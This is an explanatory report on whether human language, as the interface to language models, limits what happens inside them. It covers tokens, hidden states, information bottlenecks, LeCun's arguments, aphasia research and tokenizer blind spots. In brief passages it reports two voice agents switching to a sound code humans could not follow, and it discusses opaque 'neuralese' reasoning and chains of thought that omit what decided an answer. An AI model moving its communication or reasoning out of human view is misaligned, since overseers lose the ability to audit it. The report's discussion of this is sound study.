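# Human language as an interface to neural networks, and whether its limits constrain what happens inside

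## What does it mean to call language an interface to a neural network?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. People use these models almost entirely through language, by typing questions and reading answers. But the network produces an answer by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, and nobody decided in advance what those numbers should stand for.

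An interface is the form in which information enters and leaves a system, as opposed to the form in which the system processes it. A pocket calculator, for example, takes in and displays decimal digits but computes with two voltage levels. If its display has room for only eight digits, its circuits may or may not have the same limit. Calling language an interface to a neural network means claiming that words are to the model roughly what decimal digits are to the calculator. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about whether this comparison is right, and about whether the limits of language constrain the processing inside the model even if it is. Much of the disagreement depends on mechanical details, so it helps to follow one short prompt through a model from start to finish.

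### One prompt, from text to text

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example of entering "To be or not to" into a transformer, the dominant design for language models.

A small program first cuts the text into tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads or writes as single units. A token can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all possible tokens. Suppose it has 100,000 entries, including one for each of the five words here. The model then receives only five numbers, which give the words' positions in the list. It has no access to the shapes of the letters or the sound of the line.

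Next, a lookup table turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of, say, 4,096 numbers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) writes the starting vector at position i as WE(wᵢ) + PE(i), where WE looks up the token and PE encodes its place in the sequence. At this stage, the vector for the final "to" would be the same in any other sentence with "to" in fifth place.

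The vectors then pass through a series of layers, perhaps several dozen, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part lets a position draw on the positions before it. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each available position, and the strength of the match determines how much of each position's "value" vector it mixes in. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector rather than replacing it, so after the last layer the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added.

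Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, with every layer reading from it and adding to it. A hidden state is the vector at one layer for one position. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this vector contains little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and by the last layer the next-token prediction follows directly from it. Elhage and colleagues also found that the vectors used to read tokens in and to score them at the output mostly use a small fraction of the available dimensions. This leaves most of the stream free for other information that the layers store.

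The output layer takes the final hidden state at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token. This gives 100,000 scores, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. For this prompt, "be" should be by far the most probable token. One run through all the layers, ending in these probabilities, is called a forward pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the forward pass is deterministic. Randomness enters only afterwards, when a sampling procedure picks one token according to the probabilities.

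The chosen token, "be", joins the end of the text and enters the first layer as the sixth token, and a new forward pass produces the seventh. The model keeps the keys and values that each layer computed for earlier positions in the KV cache (for "key" and "value"), and the new position attends to them at the same layer. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers, uses the same loop, in which the model writes a step as text and then reads it back.

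Some current models may work differently. *What is neuralese?* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's Astra model reuses some of its internal layers in a loop. The description above covers the standard case, which most of the research discussed here assumes.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The weights, the adjustable numbers in all these matrices, come from training. In next-token prediction, the model processes text that people have written, and at each position an algorithm checks how much probability the model gave to the token that follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If "be" had a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.15 bits; at 0.01 it is 6.6 bits. The algorithm then changes every weight slightly to lower the penalty and repeats this, often over trillions of words.

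The training penalty depends on the hidden states only through the probabilities they lead to. Training therefore fixes the form of the input and how the output is scored, but allows any hidden states that lead to good predictions.

Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* that when the score depends on a correct final answer, this training pushes models to generate chains of thought that work for them.

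### Seventeen bits against sixty-five thousand

The loop has a bottleneck, because a forward pass ends in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers but only one token goes back in as input. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. Storing the hidden state at 16 bits per number takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many.

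Versions of this calculation are common. Zhu and colleagues compare 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, a ratio of about 2,700. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes another version from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* and lists it first among the reasons to expect developers to move to models that reason in vectors instead of text.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares the storage size of one object with the information content of another. A hidden state carries only as much information as later computation can distinguish, which depends on rounding, noise and the model's training. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) accordingly counts only the reliable bits in each number. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) multiplies the number of effective coordinates by the logarithm of the number of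 distinguishable values in each. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 of the 4,096 coordinates each took four distinguishable values, the vector would carry 2,000 bits.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a single input vector can carry. They froze a model, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector separately for each text until the model could reproduce the text with over 99% of the tokens right. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, one vector was enough for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, compared with the roughly 3,860 tokens its raw storage could hold. The model could have guessed some of those tokens without the vector. After subtracting what the model could guess, the researchers found that the vector had supplied around 4,900 bits, or 7% of its storage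 size. The figure was similar, about 4,500 bits, for strings of random words, which a model can hardly guess. Among several models of roughly a billion parameters, the maximum ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, so capacity depends on more than model size.

Even 4,900 bits is nearly 300 times what one token can carry, though the gap is less than a tenth of the size first stated. How far the figure applies to hidden states in ordinary use is also unclear, since Kuratov and colleagues searched for input vectors that no normal run of the model would produce. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of ordinary hidden states (a measure of how much information they hold) by running 262,144 sentences through a small Llama model. The entropy rose as more text came before the position, then levelled off, which took more text in deeper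 layers. This suggests that each layer has its own limit on how much information it holds, whatever its storage size.

The 17-bit figure also needs correcting, because it is the maximum for a single token. A message of about 4,000 tokens could match the raw storage of the hidden state. Actual text, however, carries far less than the maximum. When a model gives "be" a probability of 0.9, for example, the appearance of "be" conveys only 0.15 bits. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) illustrates the shortfall for notes that a model keeps for later use. The information the model had to retain came to between 110 and 281 bits, which would in theory fit in 7 to 17 tokens. But the most compact natural-language version that the reading model could still decode reliably took about 20 tokens for each component of that information. The figures for tokens and for the hidden state are therefore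 both upper limits, and nobody has a good general figure for how much information either carries in practice.

The KV cache matters more than any of this. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier results persist, but each stays at the depth where the model computed it. In a model with 32 layers, layer 20 at a new position can draw on the results of layers 1 to 19 at earlier positions, but not on those of layer 20 or above. The output of layer 32 never enters the cache. Only the sampled token travels from the top of the stack back to the bottom, where every layer can process it. The 17 bits are the width of that path alone, and each step also inherits the cached results of earlier steps. It therefore seems too strong to say, as *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* does, that everything except the sampled token is "deleted" from the point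 of view of the next forward pass and that the cache does not change this.

In one sense, the loop loses no information about the hidden state. Because the forward pass is deterministic, the weights and the text so far are enough to recompute every hidden state, and the next forward pass has both. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) lists a spread of plausible next steps, or real uncertainty about which step is right, among the things discarded at each token. Any network with enough layers to repeat the computation could recover these from the text, so the loop discards only work that has already been done. Experiments with models that feed the vector back are needed to measure how much this impairs reasoning.

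*13 Arguments* also records a simpler reply, that tokens may divide the space of hidden states into the bins that matter and drop only what is superfluous. The paper finds it hard to believe that signs descended from "mouth noises" would be the best possible code for a machine, but both views are intuitions and neither is strong evidence.

### Three things called symbols

People who argue about the limits of neural networks often talk about symbols, a word that can mean at least three things.

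- It can mean human words. "Red" and "justice" have meanings that a community of speakers maintains. They are often vague, and there are many shades and textures for which no word exists. Worries about what language cannot express are worries about words in this sense.
- It can mean tokens of any kind. A token is an entry in a finite list, and the list need not hold words. Most systems that combine text with other media convert images, audio and robot actions into tokens too, as Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, point out. A token for a patch of an image has none of the vagueness of an English adjective, but a choice among 100,000 such tokens still carries at most 17 bits.
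- It can mean the bits of the computer. Each number in a hidden state is itself a string of zeros and ones. In this sense every program on a digital computer manipulates symbols, weather simulations included, and nothing about language follows from it.

Research on artificial intelligence also uses "symbol" in a more demanding sense. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, recalls Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 hypothesis that intelligent activity consists of processes that operate on symbol structures. Rhee notes that language models compute over vectors instead of applying explicit rules to hand-coded symbols, as older systems did. An argument that a computer only shuffles symbols, and so cannot get beyond words, changes the meaning of "symbol" partway through.

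In this report, a "symbol-level limit" is a limit that comes from discrete signs or from human language, such as what a word cannot express or how little information one token carries. The term does not refer to the bits a computer uses.

### Four places for language

Language can also occupy different positions in a system. Xie and Alanwar name four: input, output, internal representation, and the channel between agents (models that act on tasks, often together). A system can use language in one position without using it in the others. A robot that follows spoken orders takes language as input and produces movement, while a program that captions photographs takes images as input and produces language.

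A chain of thought puts language in the third position in only one sense, as a medium in which the model works something out. Mechanically, each written token still leaves through the output layer and returns through the lookup table, so reasoning in text crosses the interface repeatedly, with a forward pass of vector arithmetic between crossings. Whether the hidden states during those passes are themselves organised around words is a separate question.

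Most multi-agent systems pass messages between models in plain text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen methods that pass vectors or KV caches instead. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents each confirmed that the other was a machine, then switched from English to a modem-like sound code that no human listener could follow.

They think language belongs at a model's boundary and not in its internal representation, but that leaving it out of the internals means people can no longer audit what happens there. They base this view largely on evidence about humans, such as patients who lose most of their language and can still do arithmetic. That evidence is suggestive for machines but far from decisive, and they acknowledge that others see language as the source of general intelligence and not merely an interface to it. Calling language an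 "interface" therefore takes a side in this disagreement, at least when the word implies that the important processing happens elsewhere.

### The inference in dispute

The argument from the limits of language to the limits of models runs roughly as follows.

1. A language model deals only in language.
2. Language has limits: there are things that words do not express, and a single token carries little.
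3. Whatever deals only in language has the limits of language.
4. So a language model has those limits in what it can learn, represent and work out.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, which people who use the argument tend to leave unstated. The first premise is true of a text-only model's inputs and outputs. The third is most plausible for a system that also does all its processing in language, which is a much stronger condition. The conclusion does not follow without some reason to think that a limit on inputs and outputs also limits the processing inside.

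Millière and Buckner warn against a close relative of this argument, which they call the redescription fallacy: because training minimises error in next-token prediction, a model does nothing except predict tokens, and so cannot reason. That confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. But they also think it plausible that training data and objective constrain what a model can learn and represent. Pointing at the vectors is therefore no refutation of the conclusion. An interface can shape or restrict what lies behind it, and there are several separate routes by which this one might:

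- Text may be poor evidence. A model that learns only from what people wrote down gets no direct look at anything else.
- The training objective rewards the prediction of human text, which might hold a model to human ways of thinking whatever its vectors could in principle represent.
- The vocabulary is fixed, and a single matrix has to turn 4,096 numbers into scores for 100,000 tokens. Some patterns of probability may be out of reach.
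- Every hidden state serves, sooner or later, to score tokens. Training could organise the inside around words for that reason alone.
- A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so only so many steps of computation fit between one token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats each written token as a point that people can read, which in an ordinary transformer confines unreadable computation to the forward pass behind a single token.
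- Results from the top layer get back to the bottom only in the form of a token.
- People may be unable to put hidden states into words. This would restrict what people can find out about a model, and it could hold even if the model itself were under none of the other restrictions.

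## Why might the limits of language be limits of the model?

The best-known argument that the limits of language are limits of the model comes from Jacob Browning, a philosopher of AI at New York University, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Their essay *AI and the limits of language* appeared in Noema magazine in August 2022, soon after a Google engineer declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. They argued that systems like LaMDA would stay shallow however long they were trained, because of "the limited nature of language" rather than the AI.

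### What words leave out

Browning and LeCun reject the assumption that knowledge consists of true sentences and that someone who had read everything would therefore know everything. They see language as one of several schemes for representing things, well suited to discrete objects, their properties and the relations between them, but poorly suited to irregular shapes, the motion of objects, the brushwork of a painting and the movements that keep a surfer on a wave. Pictures and recordings capture such things easily but have other gaps. For example, nobody can paint "either Picasso or Twombly". Every scheme compresses what it represents, and each leaves out different things.

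Words also convey little on their own. "The box was in the pen" could be about an ink pen or a playpen, and a reader can tell which from knowing roughly how big boxes and pens are. The essay cites research suggesting that what schoolchildren already know about a topic matters more for understanding a passage than general reading techniques do. On this view, people can communicate in imprecise language because they share an understanding of the world that they did not get from words.

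A language model gets the words without that shared understanding. Browning and LeCun grant that predicting the answer to a riddle takes some real skill, and that the network stores this skill as know-how that adapts to context, whereas older AI systems stored lists of sentences. But they consider the result shallow, like a mirror that can reflect almost anything and is only a centimetre thick. They conclude that a system with only language to learn from, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe", will never approximate human intelligence.

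An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2023) summarized this argument as "The limits of language are the limits of AI's world." The argument is about what training text contains, and it would still apply even if nothing inside the model resembled a word. The slogan is easy to misread as a claim about how a model thinks.

### When a lost distinction cannot come back

*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) makes this argument more exact by describing a chain in which the world affects what people think, their thoughts affect what they write, and their writing affects what the model represents, computes and does. Suppose two states of the world would lead people to write exactly the same things with the same probabilities. A model that learns only from the writing will then behave the same way in both, however powerful its computation. It can rearrange and combine the distinctions present in the writing,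 but it cannot recover one that the writing has lost. This limits the model only when the best response differs between the two states.

The argument seems valid, but its condition is strict. The word "red" covers thousands of shades, yet two shades are merged only if no text anywhere would differ between them, and people also write about wavelengths, paint codes and colours that clash. Individual words can be coarse without the whole written record being coarse. The surfing and brushwork examples show that some things are hard to describe. They don't show that no amount of text could distinguish them. However, some distinctions may affect text too slightly for any feasible training run to pick up, which in practice is the same as not affecting it. How many distinctions affect text too slightly or not at all is an empirical question, separate from the symbol grounding problem, which is whether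 signs connected only to other signs can mean anything.

### What has changed since 2022

Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. Browning and LeCun wrote that language models had a memory of roughly a paragraph and could explain long division without being able to do it. Current models take in whole books at once. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun himself credited language models with excellent results in programming and mathematics, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard. His examples of failure were now physical ones. He said nobody has built a robot that does tasks without any training, or a car that drives itself under all conditions, though a teenager learns to drive within hours.

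This argument is narrower than the claim about the mirror. Mathematics and computer programs already exist as symbols, so writing them down loses little, and language models have advanced far in both. The argument has held up better for physical matters, where it predicts the written record is thinnest. *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, summarises a 2025 symposium where the cognitive scientist Anna Ivanova reported that language models consistently showed gaps in physical and spatial knowledge, while text contained a surprising amount about social concepts. Her results predate the current generation of models.

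Many models now also learn from images, audio and video. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan, LeCun and colleagues (2026) call text "a lossy compression of reality" and test what happens when one network learns from text and vision together from the start. They trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on 520 billion tokens of text, alone or with a similar amount of visual material. Adding plain video did not hurt the prediction of ordinary web text and may have helped slightly, though prediction got a little worse on a collection of notes that differed more from the training text. Captioned images hurt text prediction more, which the researchers attribute to the unusual style of the captions rather than to the pictures. The models learned to predict what they would see after a movement mostly from general training on material such as video, and needed little navigation data.

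So one network can handle both vision and language with little loss of performance in either. The premise that a model deals only in language is false for such a network. This does not refute the 2022 essay, which was about systems trained on language alone. If anything, developers have followed the essay's advice by training models on images as well as text.

LeCun's estimates have also changed. Xie and Alanwar cite an earlier version in which a four-year-old has taken in about 1,000 terabytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. In an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he put both at around 100 terabytes. He assumed 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text at about three bytes each, and a child who has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives 2 megabytes per second through the eyes. The child's total is about nine times smaller than in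 the earlier version and the text about five times larger, which closes the gap. LeCun draws the same conclusion as before, but now argues that nearly all public text contains no more data than one small child has seen. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because each moment of vision mostly repeats the one before, and the storage size of a hidden state overstates its content for the same reason.

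LeCun's diagnosis has changed more than his numbers have. He has left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion to build "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says he was surprised that predicting what comes next works so well for text, after trying it on video for at least ten years. His explanation is that the number of possible next words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for all possible next frames of a video, most of whose details are unpredictable anyway, and cutting the frames into word-like patches has not helped much. He wants systems to learn an abstract representation that leaves out the unpredictable details, and to make predictions only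 within it. He argues that systems should also search for solutions to problems in that abstract space rather than among strings of tokens.

In the 2022 account, the problem is that language is a poor source for a model to learn from. In the later account, prediction succeeded because language is discrete, and the problem is a method that tries to predict every detail and reasons by generating tokens. A model trained on every video on the internet could have the same problem.

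### A limit of the medium or of its user?

The usual reply to the argument from language is that a system can use words to communicate without computing in words. Two people who play chess by post exchange only strings such as "Nf3", but they don't need to think in those strings, and their game can be as deep as one played across a board. *Persistent Homology as a Theory of Emergent Structure* (2025) describes language as an interface that preserves some features of a richer internal structure and loses others. Words remain indispensable for dealing with people, but more and more of the important computation may take place in structure that is never fully put into words.

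The chess example also shows a limit of this reply. Chess notation leaves out the wood the pieces are made of and the opponent's nervous face. Losing the wood is harmless because it never affects the best move, but losing the face might matter. The players also probably learned the game on a real board. The reply addresses what is lost between the model's internal states and its words, while the argument in *LLM Capability Limits* concerns what is lost between the world and the text. Both can be right about the same model, which might hold distinctions it cannot express and lack others that were never in the text.

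This makes it easier to see where people part ways over the inference, which ran from "a language model deals only in language" and "language has limits" to "the model has those limits":

- Browning and LeCun accept all of it for text-only systems, as long as the limits in question are limits on what a system can learn.
- Developers of multimodal models can reject the starting point, since their models do not deal only in language.
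- People who call language an interface reject the unstated step, that whatever deals only in language must have the limits of language. At most they have to concede it for learning.
- *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) rejects the starting point from the opposite direction. It holds that human language is a computational system inside the mind that generates structured thoughts, a position in the classical debate on symbols in the mind. On this view language models do not deal in language at all, only in its outward products.

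### Thought after the loss of language

Both sides argue from how humans think. If humans can think without language, then language is plausibly an interface for us and could be one for a machine. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that humans can, concluding that language "does not appear to be a prerequisite for complex thought", a passage the philosopher Daniel Rothschild quotes in *Language and Thought* (2024).

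Part of their evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Xie and Alanwar summarise studies in which people with severe aphasia still solved arithmetic and algebra problems and could reason about what other people believe. Three men with extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere and a severe loss of grammar could still calculate. The other part comes from brain imaging. A network of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes responds when people hear or read sentences, but not when they work with numbers, interpret actions or think about other minds without words. Reading computer code engages a different system, which handles demanding tasks in general, and engages the language network weakly or not at all.

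Xie and Alanwar add estimates of how fast information moves through people:

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| All senses together | about 1 billion |
| One retina | about 10 million |
| Touch | about 1 million |
| Hearing | about 100,000 |
| Smell | about 100,000 |
| Taste | about 1,000 |
| Reading | 28 to 45 |
| Speech, across 17 languages | about 39 |
| All behaviour | about 10 |

The values for touch, hearing, smell and taste date from the 1980s. The estimates come from different methods, which is presumably why the figure for speech can exceed the figure for behaviour as a whole, and they are accurate to about a factor of ten. Some neuroscientists also object that the figure for behaviour covers deliberate choices and leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which may carry most of a person's information. Even so, language is far slower than the senses and about as fast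 as conscious thought. Xie and Alanwar infer that its pace reflects a bottleneck in human cognition. A language model doesn't have that bottleneck and can train on text that would take a person thousands of years to read, so it can still take in a large amount of information through language.

### Evidence that language aids thought

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, think the dissociation proves less than it seems to. Skills that people practise heavily often become specialised and separate in the brain, so separation in adults does not show that the other skills developed without help from language. They also cite a range of findings that point the other way:

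- Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs.
- People with aphasia do worse on some reasoning tests that involve no words. They also struggle to pick out a single dimension, for instance to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour.
- Healthy adults learn new categories more easily when the categories have names, and have more trouble learning rules when something interferes with their use of language.
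- People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live in a society that counts.

The apparently contradictory findings on aphasia may be compatible. If even a few people with almost no language calculate well, language is not required while calculating. A lower average in a larger group is consistent with this, and could also result from strokes that damage neighbouring regions. The contrast with deaf children seems more informative. Lupyan and colleagues note that adults with aphasia have no marked difficulty understanding other people's beliefs, and suggest that language helps children develop this ability but is not needed to use it later. Language might help simply because people tell children what others are thinking.

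Thinking in words does not always help people or language models. At the 2025 symposium, Thomas Griffiths described tasks that people do worse when they think deliberately. On some of these tasks, writing out a chain of thought also lowered language models' scores.

Rothschild observes that the only AI systems that reason reasonably well across many subjects, such as causes, numbers and other agents, are those trained extensively on language. Systems that play games or recognise faces can be superb, but only in their own domain. He explains this by compression. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video contains far more information, but nearly all of it is irrelevant to what the owner should do next. Chess notation is also compact but covers only chess, whereas language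 can describe almost anything. A network that learns from text therefore receives ready-made the useful abstractions that a network learning from video has to find first.

Browning and LeCun see what words leave out as a loss, while Rothschild sees much of it as useful abstraction that language has already done. LeCun's later explanation of why prediction works for text is close to Rothschild's, and Rothschild cites LeCun's lectures on the point. But LeCun wants machines to learn their own abstractions, and Rothschild doubts that they can yet do so well enough for general reasoning.

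Rothschild names results that would prove him wrong, such as a system without any language training that continued videos in a way that showed strong causal, social and numerical reasoning, or a system that learned new video games as fast as people do. Xie and Alanwar report that V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and under 62 hours of robot recordings, picked up and placed objects in two laboratories with a success rate of 65 to 80%, without training there first. This is some progress, because it shows physical inference without a language model, but it covers only one domain and does not yet meet Rothschild's test. His evidence is also weaker because the lead of language-trained systems may partly reflect the enormous effort and money companies have put into text.

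### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People perceive and act on the world before they have words. Infants drop toys and watch them fall long before they can say "gravity". An adult who loses language still has decades of perception and action to draw on, along with everything language helped to build before the loss. A text-trained model has no such experience, so whatever it knows about falling toys came from sentences about them. Rothschild similarly argues that people learn many abstractions, such as objects and causes, without language, so the success of language models shows what language can do for a mind but doesn't establish what it did for human minds.

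The aphasia studies therefore address only part of the dispute. They show that one kind of thinking system can work without language, which weakens the idea that intelligent processing must consist of words. They don't test whether a system could acquire the same abilities from words alone, because none of the patients had learned that way.

Xie and Alanwar describe a study that induced something like aphasia in 18 language models. It used the method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network to identify units that respond selectively to language. Switching off these units hurt performance on language tests far more than switching off random units. According to Xie and Alanwar, it disables every task posed in words, which seems quite unlike a patient who cannot speak but can still add. However, an experimenter can show the patient a written sum, while a text-only model can receive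 the question only through language, so the result may show only that the model could no longer read.

### Language at the boundary

Xie and Alanwar also give an argument for keeping language at a model's boundary that depends less on brains and machines being alike. People need a shared code of discrete signs because their minds are separate and the only channels between them are noisy. Conscious thought is also slow, which determines how fast the code runs and how heavily it compresses. A model that talks to people is separate from their minds too, so it needs the code for conversation, but it can ignore the human limit on speed.

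This shows that a model does not need to reason in human language. Language might still be a good medium for reasoning, and the compression argument gives some reason to think so, at least for problems where we already have words for what matters.

The loss of auditability that Xie and Alanwar expect from abandoning human language is a matter of degree, because reasoning in words was never fully open to inspection. People often explain their choices with reasons that did not cause them, and a chain of thought can likewise omit what decided the answer. Tools that read a model's internals can also recover things the model does not report. In tests where a recorded voice contradicted its words, such as a young-sounding voice claiming to be elderly, audio models mostly answered from the words, even where a probe (a simple model trained to read a given property off hidden states) could still find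 information about the voice inside them. But Xie and Alanwar think that anything without a name in human language escapes both the model's report and the probe. They describe the choice as a trade-off between capacity and oversight, and would let AI agents abandon human language among themselves only if a person can still audit the exchange.

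## What do a fixed vocabulary and output layer cost the model?

The limits discussed so far come from what human words leave out. A language model's fixed vocabulary and output layer impose two further limits that don't depend on what words mean. These are easier to study because researchers can calculate or measure much of what the model loses.

### What a finite list can express

A model with a finite vocabulary can write an unlimited number of different messages because a message can be as long as necessary, just as ten digits are enough to write every whole number. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion messages of two tokens and 10⁵⁰ of ten. With a smaller vocabulary, the model needs longer messages to express the same number of different things. It can also write a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, to any precision needed by using enough decimal places.

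The messages don't have to be in a human language either, only in discrete tokens. Every photograph or recording on a computer is a string of bytes, each with one of 256 values, so 256 tokens are enough to represent any of them. Proteins and DNA are sequences of discrete units even before anyone writes them down. A protein is a chain of amino acids, nearly all from a set of twenty, and DNA is a chain built from four kinds of base. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, trained the same kind of network on English, Chinese, computer code and DNA.

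### What tokens hide

The number that stands for "cat" in the vocabulary does not show which letters the word contains. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023), in *A blind spot for large language models*, use the term "supradiegetic" for this missing information about a word's physical form, such as the shapes of its letters and the sounds of its syllables. They gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT the names of a Sumerian king and a goddess in cuneiform, and then only the ends of both names. Its descriptions were very similar, and the second time it seemed to describe signs that were no longer there. This is an extreme case, since there is little text about cuneiform to learn from, and the model is long out of date.

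The text hidden inside a token also depends on the model's vocabulary. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens in Claude and five in Gemini or Grok.

Models can still learn to spell, because text contains indirect evidence of spelling. People make typing errors, sort lists alphabetically, explain acronyms and spell out their surnames, and a model that has learned which letters a token contains will predict such passages better. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word from the hidden states of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In most layers, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on words they had not been trained on. But when the researchers prompted the models to count a letter's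 occurrences, with a correct answer of one, two or three, most did little better than chance, and some nearly always answered "1".

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right count and that their last layers then suppress it. The probe results don't establish the first claim. A probe learns to count from examples, so its success shows that information about the letters is present, but not that the model has added it up. The main evidence for suppression comes from prompts that the models answered wrongly, where the wrong answer had to be ahead by the last layer anyway. Better evidence comes from an intervention on one component in the final layer of a Qwen model, which showed that the component worked against the correct answer. The models also had to answer in a single forward pass, so they couldn't write the word out letter by letter first.

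Somewhat newer models do much better. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks such as counting the characters in a word. Given four worked examples, the smallest Qwen3.5 model counted correctly 70% of the time and the largest 96%. Most of the larger models also scored above 90% at saying whether a word contains a given letter and whether it is a palindrome.

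Accuracy at counting characters fell steeply as English words took up more tokens. Without a chain of thought, it was 98% for words of one token and 46% for words of six or more. With a chain of thought, it was 100% and 75%. Random strings of letters were often easier than English words of the same length. Larni and colleagues attribute this to the number of characters hidden in each token, which averaged 3.2 for English but only 1.9 for random strings.

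This is probably part of the explanation. But the models were almost always right about single-token words, where the letters are all hidden inside one token. They may simply have learned the lengths of common tokens and made mistakes when adding several together. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which makes them harder to count in any case. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the number of tokens matters by itself. Every model it tested was better at counting the items in a list when they were random strings than when they were common words, although the random strings took about four times as many tokens.

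All eight models did poorly when given a text of 200 to 500 words and two character positions and asked to copy out the text between those positions. The best model succeeded 7% of the time. Larni and colleagues recommend using ordinary code for such tasks, which a model with access to a programming tool can do. They did not test the largest models, so their figures do not measure the best current performance.

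### Doing without a fixed vocabulary

Developers could avoid hidden letters by giving the model single bytes. The difficulty is cost, because the same text then takes several times as many steps. Hwang and colleagues deal with this by letting the network learn where to divide the text. Their design, called H-Net, works in three stages:

1. A small network reads the bytes and produces a vector for each one. It compares neighbouring vectors and starts a new chunk wherever the two point in sufficiently different directions.
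2. Only the vector at the start of each chunk goes on to a much larger main network, which does most of the work.
3. Another small network spreads the results back over the individual bytes and predicts the next byte.

All three parts are trained together. With the same data and computation, this model did slightly better at sizes above a billion parameters than a strong transformer with ordinary tokens. A version that groups chunks into larger chunks matched a token-based transformer twice its size. It also handled text with altered characters much better. The gains were larger in text without spaces between words. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 66.3%. On DNA, the model needed about a quarter as much data as byte-level models without chunks.

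So a fixed vocabulary of word-like pieces is convenient but not necessary. The learned chunks were still about as long as ordinary tokens, at 4.5 to 5 bytes. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network finds natural units, though they also set a target for the average chunk length during training. Bytes also don't restore everything that Zimmerman and colleagues found missing. The byte for "b" is no more similar to the byte for "d" than to any other, so the input still doesn't show how the letters look or sound.

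### When the inside is narrower than the interface

The output layer produces more numbers than it receives, although people usually picture a rich interior behind a narrow interface. The layer has to compute scores for 100,000 tokens from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so it can't set them all independently.

The smallest example has a hidden state of one number, h, and a vocabulary of three tokens, say "cold", "mild" and "hot". The output layer scores each token by multiplying h by that token's weight. If the weights are −1, 0 and 1, the scores are −h, 0 and h. "Hot" scores highest when h is positive, "cold" scores highest when h is negative, and all three tie when h is zero. The probability of "mild" is 1/(1 + eʰ + e⁻ʰ), which is never more than one third, even if the layers below have worked out that the weather is certainly mild. Of the six possible rankings of the three tokens, the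 model can produce only two without ties.

The general version concerns a table of log-probabilities with one row for every context and one column for every token. If the hidden state has d numbers, each row of scores is a weighted sum of d fixed patterns, which are the columns of the output matrix. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every entry in a row, which adds at most one more pattern, so the table has rank at most d + 1. In the weather example, each row is h × (−1, 0, 1) minus a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so the rank is at most 2, whereas a table for three tokens can have rank 3.

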